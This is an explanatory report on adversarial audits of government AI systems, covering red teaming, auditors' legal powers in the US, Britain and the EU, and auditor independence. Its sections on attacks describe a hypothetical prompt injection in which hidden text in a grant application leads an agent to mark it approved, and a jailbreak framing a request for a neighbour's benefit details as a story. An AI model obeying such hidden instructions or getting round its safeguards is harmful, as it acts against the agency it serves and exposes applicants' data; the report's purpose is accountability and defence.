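# Adversarial audits of government AI systems: who tests, what they test and what they publish

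## What is an adversarial audit of a government AI system?

In an adversarial audit, people deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails, then report the results to someone outside the organisation that runs it. For a government AI system, the results may go to a parliament, a court, a public watchdog or the public. If a tax office hires specialists to attack its own fraud-detection software, the test counts as an adversarial audit only once the findings are reported to someone outside the office.

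The method comes from the military. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, American war games set a "blue team" against a "red team" that played the enemy, and computer security borrowed the name for specialists who break into a network with its owner's permission. AI developers then borrowed it too. Their testers typically learn what a model must not do and try one input after another until it does it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It finds that most such exercises with generative AI follow four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to correct the model and test later ones. An audit also requires someone to tell an outsider what the testers found, which none of these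 four steps does.

### How it differs from other tests

Several other examinations resemble an adversarial audit, and officials sometimes offer one in place of another. The question and the recipient tell them apart.

| Examination | Question | Usual recipient of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | What could a capable adversary do to this organisation, and which defences would stop it? | The organisation under attack |
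| Penetration test | Can testers get past this system's security features within agreed limits? | The system's owner |
| Benchmark evaluation | How does the model score on a fixed set of tasks? | Developers, buyers and readers of published scores |
| Compliance audit | Are the required rules, documents and controls in place? | A regulator or the operator's management |
| Adversarial audit | How does the system fail under attack, and with what consequences? | Someone other than the operator |

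A red team is a group of people who attack a system with permission, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The same group can work on both private exercises and audits. The *red team* entry in the computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a private exercise, in which the team aims to improve the organisation's own security by showing what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders. Penetration testing is usually narrower. Several of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describe assessors who try to defeat a system's security features under specific constraints. One adds that the testers often launch real attacks on real systems and data, and look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would.

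Compliance auditors check a system against regulatory requirements without attacking it. *Algorithmic audit*, by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, describes how auditors establish whether a system may meet such requirements. It also reports that some of the forum's members have audited systems in formal cases that led to enforcement. A system can have every document in order and still fail the first time someone attacks it. It can also withstand attack but lack a lawful basis.

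Benchmarks are popular because they are cheap and repeatable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice on draft guidance, recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot serve every purpose. An earlier NIST pilot, ARIA 0.1, illustrates how results from a fixed test and from live attackers can differ. NIST (2025) tested applications with pre-set prompts, with red teamers told to break the safeguards, and with ordinary users in realistic settings. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, one travel planner scored 0.72 on the pre-set prompts and 2.88 with the red teamers. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the pre-set prompts and 3.39 with the red teamers. These are example scores from a pilot, and each method used a partly different set of questions, so the size of the gaps means little.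 Still, a buyer who saw only the travel planner's score on the pre-set prompts would have had little warning of its higher score with the red teamers.

These terms are less settled than the table suggests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that "AI red teaming" covers a broad range of practices, and that people disagree about when it works partly because they are confused about what they can learn from it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, uses "adversarial audit" differently in its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), to mean any study by independent outsiders who have only restricted access and no help from the developer. When Eticas examined VioGén, Spain's risk-assessment tool for gender-based violence, it could not obtain the original database, so it used a public record of homicide victims. Through a civil society group, the Ana Bella Foundation,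 it also reached women who had suffered such violence.

Under Eticas's definition, a public auditor with full access to the code cannot conduct an adversarial audit, but a researcher who only collects outputs can. If the definition instead depends on whether the auditor attacks the system and who receives the findings, the public auditor can conduct one and the researcher cannot. This second definition seems better for government systems, because some public bodies can demand access that outsiders lack, and it would be odd if using that power made their work less adversarial.

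### Four kinds of government system

Agencies use *scoring models* to select people for investigation. The model scores each benefit claim, tax return or visa application, and officials investigate the cases with the highest scores. If the model learned from old investigations that concentrated on one district, its records will contain more fraud from that district because more people looked for it there, and its scores will lead investigators back there. Eticas calls this historical bias, and warns that even accurate data can produce it.

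*Face recognition* compares an image from a camera with stored photographs and returns the likely matches. A border gate that uses it might work for nearly every traveller but repeatedly reject people whose disability affects the face, and the agency could easily miss this. Eticas audited face recognition in the insurance sector and found that researchers had shown bias against women and people of colour but had not tested the technology on people with visible disabilities.

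*Chatbots* draft letters and search files for staff, or answer questions from the public. They can fail by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, and NIST counted both as violations in its ARIA pilot. Both deserve equal attention in a public service. For example, a housing chatbot tuned to avoid legal advice might withhold an appeal deadline that the agency prints on its own forms, and a tenant might then miss the deadline.

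*Agents* act in other systems. NIST (2025), in a glossary of attacks on machine learning, defines them as programs that take in information and act on their own towards a goal that someone else has set. For example, an agent might read grant applications and update the case files. An applicant could attach a document containing text that no human reader would notice, instructing the agent to mark the application as approved. If the agent does so, the error goes straight into the record, whereas a clerk who reads a chatbot's bad answer has a chance to catch it.

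### Flaws, vulnerabilities and two attacks on language models

A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour that lets a system break a safety, security or fairness policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI failures, includes unwritten policies. It treats "flaw" as the broadest category, which covers problems that involve no malice and have not yet harmed anyone. The fraud model that keeps sending investigators to the same district has a flaw, which can do damage even if nobody attacks the system.

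A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the same fraud model gives a low score to every claim that leaves a certain optional box empty, a dishonest claimant who discovers this can leave the box empty. The vulnerability is *live* while the agency keeps using the model without fixing or blocking the flaw. Retraining the model so that the empty box no longer lowers the score would be a fix. Sending all claims with an empty box to a human clerk would be a *mitigation*, a measure that reduces the harm without removing the flaw. Longpre and colleagues use "vulnerability" more loosely, for any conditions that may lead to an incident, meaning an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The narrower sense is more useful here because secrecy matters most where an attacker exists.

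Chatbots and agents run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. Two kinds of attack on them recur. One is a *jailbreak*, in which the user writes an input that makes the model do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might present a request for a neighbour's benefit details as part of a story, and a badly protected chatbot might answer it.

In a *prompt injection*, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, as the grant applicant did, and the model follows them against the interest of the agency using it. The attack works because the software combines the operator's instructions and the outsider's document into a single text, and the model can't reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only process. NIST calls this the indirect form, and also uses "prompt injection" for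 a direct form in which the user types the instructions.

### Who is involved

The grant agent example involves six parties. The *agency* decides what the agent may do and is responsible for its decisions. An *integrator*, usually a contractor, connects the language model to the case files, writes its standing instructions and sets its permissions. The model's *developer* trained it and probably sells it to thousands of other customers. The *auditor* attacks the assembled system. The *legislature* approves the funding, writes the law and can demand an explanation. The *people affected* are the applicants, who have some of the best evidence of failure because they experience the decisions directly. One organization can fill more than one role, as when an agency builds and runs its own model.

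Each party can fix something different. The developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, the integrator can remove the agent's power to approve anything, and the agency can have a clerk check every payment before it is made. A report sent to only one of them may miss the one who could act fastest. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on to others by default.

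It also matters what the auditor attacks. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about whole organisations, and that AI practitioners have shrunk it to a hunt for defects in single models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025)

One paper that argues for public testing by third parties describes the main aim of existing practice as seeing the entire "harm surface" of a model or system. For government, the right target is the system. Testers who attack only the grant agent's language model, with no case files attached, can learn that it follows hidden instructions but not whether an approval would then go through. CSET makes the same point about any application that exchanges data with other services.

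### What sets the government case apart

Private companies run all four kinds of system too, and much of the testing is identical. Four circumstances make the government's version harder.

People often cannot opt out of a government AI system. A customer who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks, but a claimant has only one benefits office and a taxpayer only one tax authority. Some services keep a paper form or a staffed counter as an alternative, but people have no such choice with a fraud score, since they may never learn that it exists. Agencies therefore face little of the market pressure that sometimes pushes companies to repair bad products, so repairs depend more on public evidence.

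The state may also control its own auditor through appointments, budgets or the auditor's contract, which can undermine the auditor's independence. It can classify the findings and impose criminal penalties for disclosure, in addition to the kind of confidentiality agreement a company can use. Secrecy is sometimes justified, for instance when a report describes how to get past a border check. But a government could also classify a report because it is embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell which reason applied without reading it.

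Finally, procurement slows repairs. A firm that wrote its own software may be able to change it the same day, but an agency that bought a system may first have to settle whether the contract covers the repair, find the money and repeat a security approval. Switching the function off is quicker, but doing so harms people if the function pays their benefits. A vulnerability can therefore remain exploitable long after the auditor reports it.

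### The conflict between accountability and security

The public needs evidence that a system fails, but an attacker can use some of that evidence. If the details are left out, a legislature has to take the agency's word for how serious a failure was and whether the repair worked, but publishing all of them gives a working method to anyone who wants to cheat the system. CSET found both concerns among people who test AI. It accepts that revealing how testers look for vulnerabilities carries a security risk, but reports that participants from every background at its December 2024 workshop wanted more transparency.

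Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, is a partial answer to the question of when to publish a vulnerability. The finder first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. This works best when a fix is possible and reasonably quick, and neither is certain for a government's AI.

The conflict is sharper for some findings than for others. The rate at which a fraud model wrongly flags people in each district is very useful to a legislature and of little use to a fraudster. The exact wording of a jailbreak is very useful to an attacker but adds little for readers who trust the auditor's account of what it did. The empty box on the claim form is a harder case. An honest claimant who filled it in, and was investigated partly for that reason, has a strong interest in knowing about it, but publishing the finding would also show dishonest claimants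 how to avoid investigation.

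## Who can carry out such an audit, and with what powers?

An auditor who suspects that a fraud model has a weakness like the empty box needs a way to test it. If the weakness exists, somebody has to make the agency fix the model, and the auditor has to be free to report the result. Six kinds of auditor might do this work, and their legal powers differ widely.

A *supreme audit institution* is a state's highest public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. An *inspector general* is a watchdog inside a US federal agency who reports to both the agency head and Congress. *Technical institutes* are government bodies that test AI models. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI).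 *Military test offices* test equipment before the armed forces rely on it. *EU supervisors* enforce data protection law and the European Union's 2024 AI Act. *Outsiders* are contractors or uninvited researchers.

| Auditor | Legal basis | Who commissions the work | Can it compel access? | Can it order a fix? | Can it publish without the agency's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme audit institution (GAO) | Statute | Congress or the GAO itself | Yes, to records, through a court if necessary | No | Yes, except for classified or legally protected material |
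| Inspector general | Statute | The inspector general, sometimes at Congress's request | Yes, to agency records and, by subpoena, to contractors' records | No | Yes, unless a law forbids disclosure |
| Technical institute (CAISSI, AISI) | No dedicated statute; voluntary agreements | Government, with developers' cooperation | No | No | CAISSI: no, in practice. AISI: it is part of a ministry and relies on developers' cooperation |
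| Military test office (US) | Statute | Congress, by requiring tests of major programmes | Yes, within the defence department | No, but full production must wait for its report | It reports to Congress; the public version omits secrets |
| EU supervisor | EU regulations | The supervisor, on its own initiative or after a complaint | Yes, including source code under strict conditions | Yes | Largely, within confidentiality rules |
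| Contractor | Contract | The agency or another auditor | Only what the contract grants | No | Only if the contract allows it |
| Uninvited researcher | None, beyond any permission the agency has published | Nobody | No | No | Usually, at the researcher's own legal risk |

Only the EU supervisors can both demand to inspect a system and order its operator to change it. American public auditors have strong rights of access, mostly to records, but they must persuade someone else to act on what they find. An agency's files on its fraud model are useful, but an adversarial audit also requires attacking the model, and a right to read the files does not clearly include that.

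### The GAO and the inspectors general

Under *Availability of information and inspection of records* (31 USC 716), the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, may obtain whatever agency records the office needs for an audit and may sue to get them. The process begins with a letter to the agency head giving the legal authority and reason for the request, and the agency then has 20 days to respond. The GAO can also subpoena some records held outside government. But it may not sue or issue subpoenas over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that the U.S. Code specifically exempts from disclosure to the GAO.

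For the grant agent described earlier, the GAO could probably obtain the contract, the agent's standing instructions and the results of any tests. To attack the agent itself, GAO staff would need the agency's cooperation, unless they could reach the agent the way any applicant does. They have posed as applicants before, for instance by seeking subsidised health insurance under invented identities. Testing the agent this way would be *black-box* testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. *White-box* testers also see the model, code, data and configuration.

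The GAO cannot order an agency to fix a system. It publishes recommendations, and the agency must tell Congress what it has done about them. Like the GAO, Britain's National Audit Office has a statutory right to see government documents but cannot order a department to change its software.

Inspectors general have broader access to their own agencies. The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* gives them access to all of their agency's records despite any other law, unless a provision passed by Congress expressly names the inspector general and limits that access. The Code also lets them investigate and report on whatever they judge necessary, and subpoena documents and data. The subpoena power matters for AI because a contractor may hold the evidence. If an integrator wrote the grant agent's instructions and kept the test logs on its own computers, an inspector general could still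 subpoena both.

An agency head has general supervision over the inspector general but may not stop an audit, according to the *IG Act*, the founding law as posted by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG). Congress made exceptions for sensitive subjects. The U.S. Code lets the Treasury Secretary block certain audits, including some that touch on serious threats to national security. Its *Title 5, §408* puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the Defense Secretary's control when an audit needs access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans. The President can also remove an inspector general, which can affect the office's independence.

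Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general who sends the agency head a final recommendation for corrective action must post the document online within three days, unless another law prohibits disclosure. That leaves little time to fix a vulnerability in a system that is in use. A recommendation to "stop lowering the score of claims with an empty box" would reach dishonest claimants long before most agencies could retrain a model, so the inspector general would have to word it more generally or find a legal ground for withholding the detail.

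### The technical institutes and the USAi agreement

The technical institutes have skills that many public auditors lack, but almost no legal power. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let government evaluators test models before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it models with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators could test the models' underlying capabilities. An auditor with a subpoena might never get such access, because a subpoena for records does not require a company to build a special version of its product.

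A company can, however, withdraw from a voluntary agreement. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to heed CAISI, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and it still was not publishing them in November. That month, officials were reported to have asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

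AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has more money and staff than CAISI, and Transformer found more evidence of its influence. In the safety documents for recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic both credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and neither credited CAISI with any. AISI also works with other public bodies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and shares its results with regulators. An institute can therefore get problems fixed without having powers itself, provided that those who have them act on its findings.

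The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in June 2026, would write the American centre's existing role into law. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Both institutes mostly test developers' models, but one agreement brings CAISI closer to the government's own systems. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. The memorandum covers USAi, a GSA platform on which agencies can try out and adopt generative AI models.

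GSA announced that, under the agreement, CAISI would provide tools and guidance to help GSA evaluate models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. They also planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the work would cover security as well as performance, and that agencies would get tools to measure systems after deployment. Tests in real workflows are an advance because they cover the assembled system.

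Even so, the arrangement as announced helps the government with its own quality control and is far from an outside audit. GSA runs the USAi platform, wants agencies to use it and evaluates the models on it. An outside auditor would have no stake in whether USAi succeeded and would report to someone other than GSA. Neither announcement promises to publish results or gives CAISI the right to test against GSA's wishes. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not respond when asked what the agency's current evaluation practices were and whether it planned to make the assessments public. The same arrangement could produce adversarial audits if GSA gave the findings to Congress and included hostile testing.

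### What agencies must test themselves

For most civilian systems in the US, the agency that uses the AI is also responsible for testing it. The governing document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget that replaced one from the Biden administration.

The strictest rules apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The budget office presumes that certain uses qualify, including fraud detection in government services, risk assessments of visa applicants and the identification of criminal suspects. This presumption would almost certainly cover the fraud model with the empty box, but it might not cover a housing chatbot that only answers questions, even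 if a wrong answer causes a tenant to lose an appeal. An agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to its Chief AI Officer, who is in charge of its AI policy, why a particular use does not meet the definition.

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it may query the AI service and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second option is weak because the vendor runs the test on its own product. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer within the agency who took no part in the development then comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

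After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also offer people harmed by a decision human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and accept feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until early April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

None of these steps requires anyone to attack the system. The budget office lists deliberate manipulation of AI among the things that can create risk, but it doesn't require agencies to have a red team try it. An agency could follow M-25-21 faithfully, test its fraud model on thousands of ordinary claims and never learn about the empty box. The memo requires more than paperwork, but in the terms used here, checking whether an agency follows it is a compliance audit.

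The requirements also have exceptions. The Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary, as far as law and policy allow. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process came from the Biden-era memo and that the explicit requirement to disclose waivers was new. Small, temporary pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices, intelligence agencies need not follow them, and the memo does not cover AI inside national security systems.

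The definition of high-impact AI may matter more than any waiver. Hiring is on the budget office's list of presumed high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. This reading is possible because a tool that only "supports" a human evaluator may not be a principal basis for the decision. Whether it is depends on how often the evaluator disagrees with the tool, which an agency would have to measure.

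Purchase contracts give agencies further powers. A GSA clause for new contracts that involve large language models and government data took effect on October 19, 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If a model works through intermediate steps, as an agent does, contractors must also provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail. That trail could help an auditor find where a grant agent went wrong, though it need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

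These rights let the government, as a customer, test a product without asking the vendor's permission, but they give outsiders no right to run the tests or see the results. An "automated assessment" also sounds more like a benchmark than a red team. The government can also look for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that people could read it very differently.

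### MITRE's proposal for compulsory red teaming

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had already proposed a stronger system in *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the next presidential administration. It wanted the White House to require independent parties to red-team high-risk AI before the executive branch acquired it, and to keep doing so while agencies used it. MITRE reasoned that models, attacks and uses all change, so a test makes a system safer only in the areas the testers examined. It also wanted the government to publish red-team reports where appropriate.

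Under the memo's timetable, the administration would begin preparing the mandates in its first 100 days, direct agencies to carry out independent red teaming within six months, and publish as much as was feasible within a year. Oversight offices would collect the reports and answer to the administration. If the White House had adopted the plan, many agencies would have faced adversarial audits as a condition of buying AI.

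M-25-21, which came out about nine months later, did not adopt MITRE's central requirement. It kept testing before deployment but let agencies do the testing themselves, with an internal reviewer. The CAISI agreement and the GSA clause later added methods and contractual rights, but neither created a duty to bring in an independent red team or publish its report. MITRE's position deserves some caution, since MITRE would have been a natural candidate for the work it wanted the government to require. However, it does not sell products and has no shareholders.

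In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a narrower version of this idea, with federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. The candidates include one of MITRE's centres. The proposal responds to a June executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of new AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the paper argues that nobody outside the process can catch its errors. This would put an independent check on the classification of developers' models, but it would not provide for red-teaming the AI systems that benefits offices use.

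### Military test offices

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, but the Pentagon has its own testers for them. The most powerful is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Congress gave the Director access to all the defence department records and data that the job requires. A major weapons programme may not move beyond limited early production until users have tried the system under realistic conditions, known as operational testing, and the Director has reported on the results to the Defense Secretary and Congress. The contractor's employees may not help conduct those tests.

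In the department's cyber testing, testers first look for vulnerabilities with the programme's help, and a red team then acts as an enemy trying to disrupt the programme's mission. This makes the military arrangement the closest thing in the US government to a compulsory adversarial audit, at least for major programmes. An AI tool that a base buys for its personnel office would probably not count as a major programme.

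The Director cannot order a contractor to repair anything, and the Defense Secretary can still proceed after a bad report. But Congress will have read the report by then, which makes it awkward to ignore. The published versions leave out classified and other sensitive details.

### Supervisors in the European Union

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions, such as the European Commission and the border agency Frontex, handle personal data. It can demand information, enter premises, order an institution to comply with the law and ban a particular use of data. Article 74 of the AI Act also makes it the *market surveillance authority* for AI that EU institutions use, which means it checks those systems against the law and can force unlawful ones out of use. This role does not cover the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. The Supervisor is independent of the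 institutions it oversees and can fine them.

National authorities do the same job for national governments. For high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts, the Act generally gives the role to data protection authorities or to bodies with equivalent independence. Where their work requires it, they get full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can get source code only if they show that they need it to assess whether the system complies, and that they have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. If a system doesn't comply, the authority can require the responsible company or public body to correct, withdraw or recall it.

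General EU product law also lets market surveillance authorities acquire products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them for evidence, which suits an adversarial audit unusually well. However, an authority may not have the staff to do this to a border-control model.

Article 77 covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and some ombudsmen. They can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system when they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve them closely. An equality body that heard complaints about the border gate and facial disability could get the gate tested without having its own laboratory. The article does not let it order a repair.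 It might also have to publish its conclusion without all the evidence, because confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and public security.

These powers will be of limited use for a while because in 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk AI rules that they enforce. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as benefits, policing and border control, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Data protection law applies in the meantime, so a supervisor can act if a fraud model misuses personal data. The Act doesn't cover systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

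### Outsiders with a contract

A contractor's powers come from the contract. Before the attack starts, the two sides agree on *rules of engagement*, the written limits on what testers may attack, how and when. Without these rules, a penetration test is legally hard to distinguish from a criminal intrusion. The contract also sets whether the testers see the code and usually who may read the report, so an agency that dislikes the result can often keep it private.

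What an outside firm can examine and report can depend on who hires it. Inspectors general may hire outside experts, and they can subpoena records and choose what to investigate. An agency's technology office could hire the same firm but may prefer a short report. Paying specialists through an inspector general or the GAO looks like the most practical way for a government to get adversarial audits soon and without new legislation.

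### Outsiders without an invitation

A researcher who tests a system uninvited may break computer-misuse law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence to cover people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not those who misuse information they were entitled to see. Someone who types odd questions into a public chatbot therefore faces less legal risk than someone who uses deceptive prompts to make it open another person's file. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as enacted in 1990, contained no special defence for good-faith researchers.

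In May 2022, the US Justice Department reduced the risk of prosecution by telling federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the accused was doing good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. It doesn't protect a researcher who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that bring civil suits.

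Agencies can go further and give permission in advance. In 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the defence of civilian federal networks, ordered civilian agencies to publish *vulnerability disclosure policies*. Each policy lists the systems outsiders may test, the methods they may use and how to report a finding. It also includes a *safe harbour*, the publishing agency's promise not to recommend or pursue legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith. Agencies may ask researchers to wait a reasonable time before publishing their findings, but may not otherwise restrict disclosure.

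An agency can permit testing only of the systems it controls. The grant agent may run on the agency's website while its language model runs on the developer's computers. The agency can invite people to attack its website, but that doesn't bind the developer, which may close the account of anyone who tries a jailbreak. Researchers would need both the agency and the developer to permit the same tests.

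It is doubtful that these protections cover AI flaws that are not security bugs. A prompt injection that makes the grant agent approve a payment is easy to describe as a security flaw, because an outsider has made the system do something its owner forbade. That description doesn't fit a border gate that rejects people with facial disabilities, since nobody has broken into it. The Justice Department's policy and CISA's order both concern security weaknesses, so a researcher looking for discrimination cannot safely assume that either applies. An agency could extend its own policy to unfair or unreliable behaviour, but the order does not require it to. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who grants exceptions to the US ban on breaking digital locks, declined a proposed exception for research into bias and other unwanted behaviour in generative AI.

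A researcher testing a scoring model from outside might have to file pairs of invented benefit claims that differ in one detail to find the empty box. Lying to a federal agency on a claim can be a crime whatever the motive, and the 2022 policy covers only the computer-crime statute. Eticas avoided this problem by using records and interviews to examine VioGén, but those sources show who has been harmed more readily than how a cheat could exploit the model.

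## What makes an auditor independent, and how is independence lost?

Full legal power to examine the fraud model and report on it is much less useful to an inspector general whom the President can dismiss before the report appears, or whose money for specialist testers runs out halfway through. Public auditors worried about this long before benefits offices used AI, and two documents contain most of their conclusions.

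### The Yellow Book and the Mexico Declaration

The GAO publishes the US *Government Auditing Standards*, which auditors call the Yellow Book. Federal inspectors general must follow it in their audits. It asks for independence of mind, meaning that auditors really can judge objectively, and independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed outsider would believe they can. It then lists seven threats:

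- *Self-interest*: a financial or other interest sways the auditor, who might hope for a job with the grant agent's developer.
- *Self-review*: auditors must judge work that they or their colleagues did earlier, such as safeguards they helped to design.
- *Bias*: political, ideological or social convictions make the auditor less objective.
- *Familiarity*: the auditor has a long or close relationship with the people under audit.
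- *Undue influence*: someone outside the audit organisation puts pressure on its judgement.
- *Management participation*: the auditor has taken decisions that belong to the agency's managers, such as approving the agent's release.
- *Structural threat*: the audit body's place within government keeps it from working or reporting objectively.

The Yellow Book's examples of undue influence include interfering with an audit's scope, restricting its funds, overruling what a report says, and threatening to replace an auditor over a disagreement about the findings. Its safeguards against the structural threat mainly involve the legislature. An audit body inside government can count as independent of the agencies it audits if, for instance, the legislature appoints and can remove its head.

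INTOSAI, the international association of supreme audit institutions, adopted the Mexico Declaration in 2007. Under its eight principles, an audit institution should have a legal framework that works in practice, secure tenure for its head, a broad mandate with full discretion, unrestricted access to information, a right and duty to report, freedom to decide what its reports contain and when to publish them, effective follow-up of its recommendations, and financial and managerial autonomy.

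Most of this comes down to five questions.

| Question | What the Yellow Book warns about | What the Mexico Declaration asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | Threats to replace an auditor over findings | Secure tenure |
| Who sets the budget? | Restrictions on funds | Financial autonomy and adequate resources |
| Who chooses the targets? | Outside interference with scope | Full discretion within a broad mandate |
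| Who controls access? | Law should guarantee access to records and officials | Unrestricted access to information |
| Who decides on publication? | Power to overrule a report's contents | Freedom over content, timing and publication |

All five concern pressure from other people, so they don't cover threats that arise within the audit team. For example, if CAISI audited the USAi tests it had agreed to help GSA with, it would be reviewing its own work, no matter how secure its director's job was.

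### CAISI's directors

Neither document binds CAISI, a small centre inside the Commerce Department. But CAISI is the closest thing the civilian US government has to a standing team that tests AI systems by attacking them, so an outside audit of a federal chatbot might well depend on its staff or methods. Within eight months in 2026, events raised most of the five questions about CAISI.

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. The reason is less certain than the departure. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post account that the White House removed Burns once it realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding.

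One version of that reason is defensible, because a director who came from Anthropic would be testing Anthropic's models. Under the Yellow Book, this would create self-interest and familiarity threats. But the usual remedy is to keep the person off work involving their former employer, and the government didn't apply a general ban. Transformer reported in July that the centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI.

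Burns's successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. The Commerce Department confirmed that he was leaving. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Fall had resigned, but elsewhere in the same letter he wrote that the White House had ousted him (Khanna, 2026). The public evidence supports only the resignation. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

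### The deleted announcement and the June instruction

The Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. Reuters checked the site and found that the page was gone by the afternoon of May 11 (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The link later led to CAISI's general page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions.

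In June, unnamed people said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners.

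More seriously, the same article's sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. When asked, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, that "the entire administration is working closely together", and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

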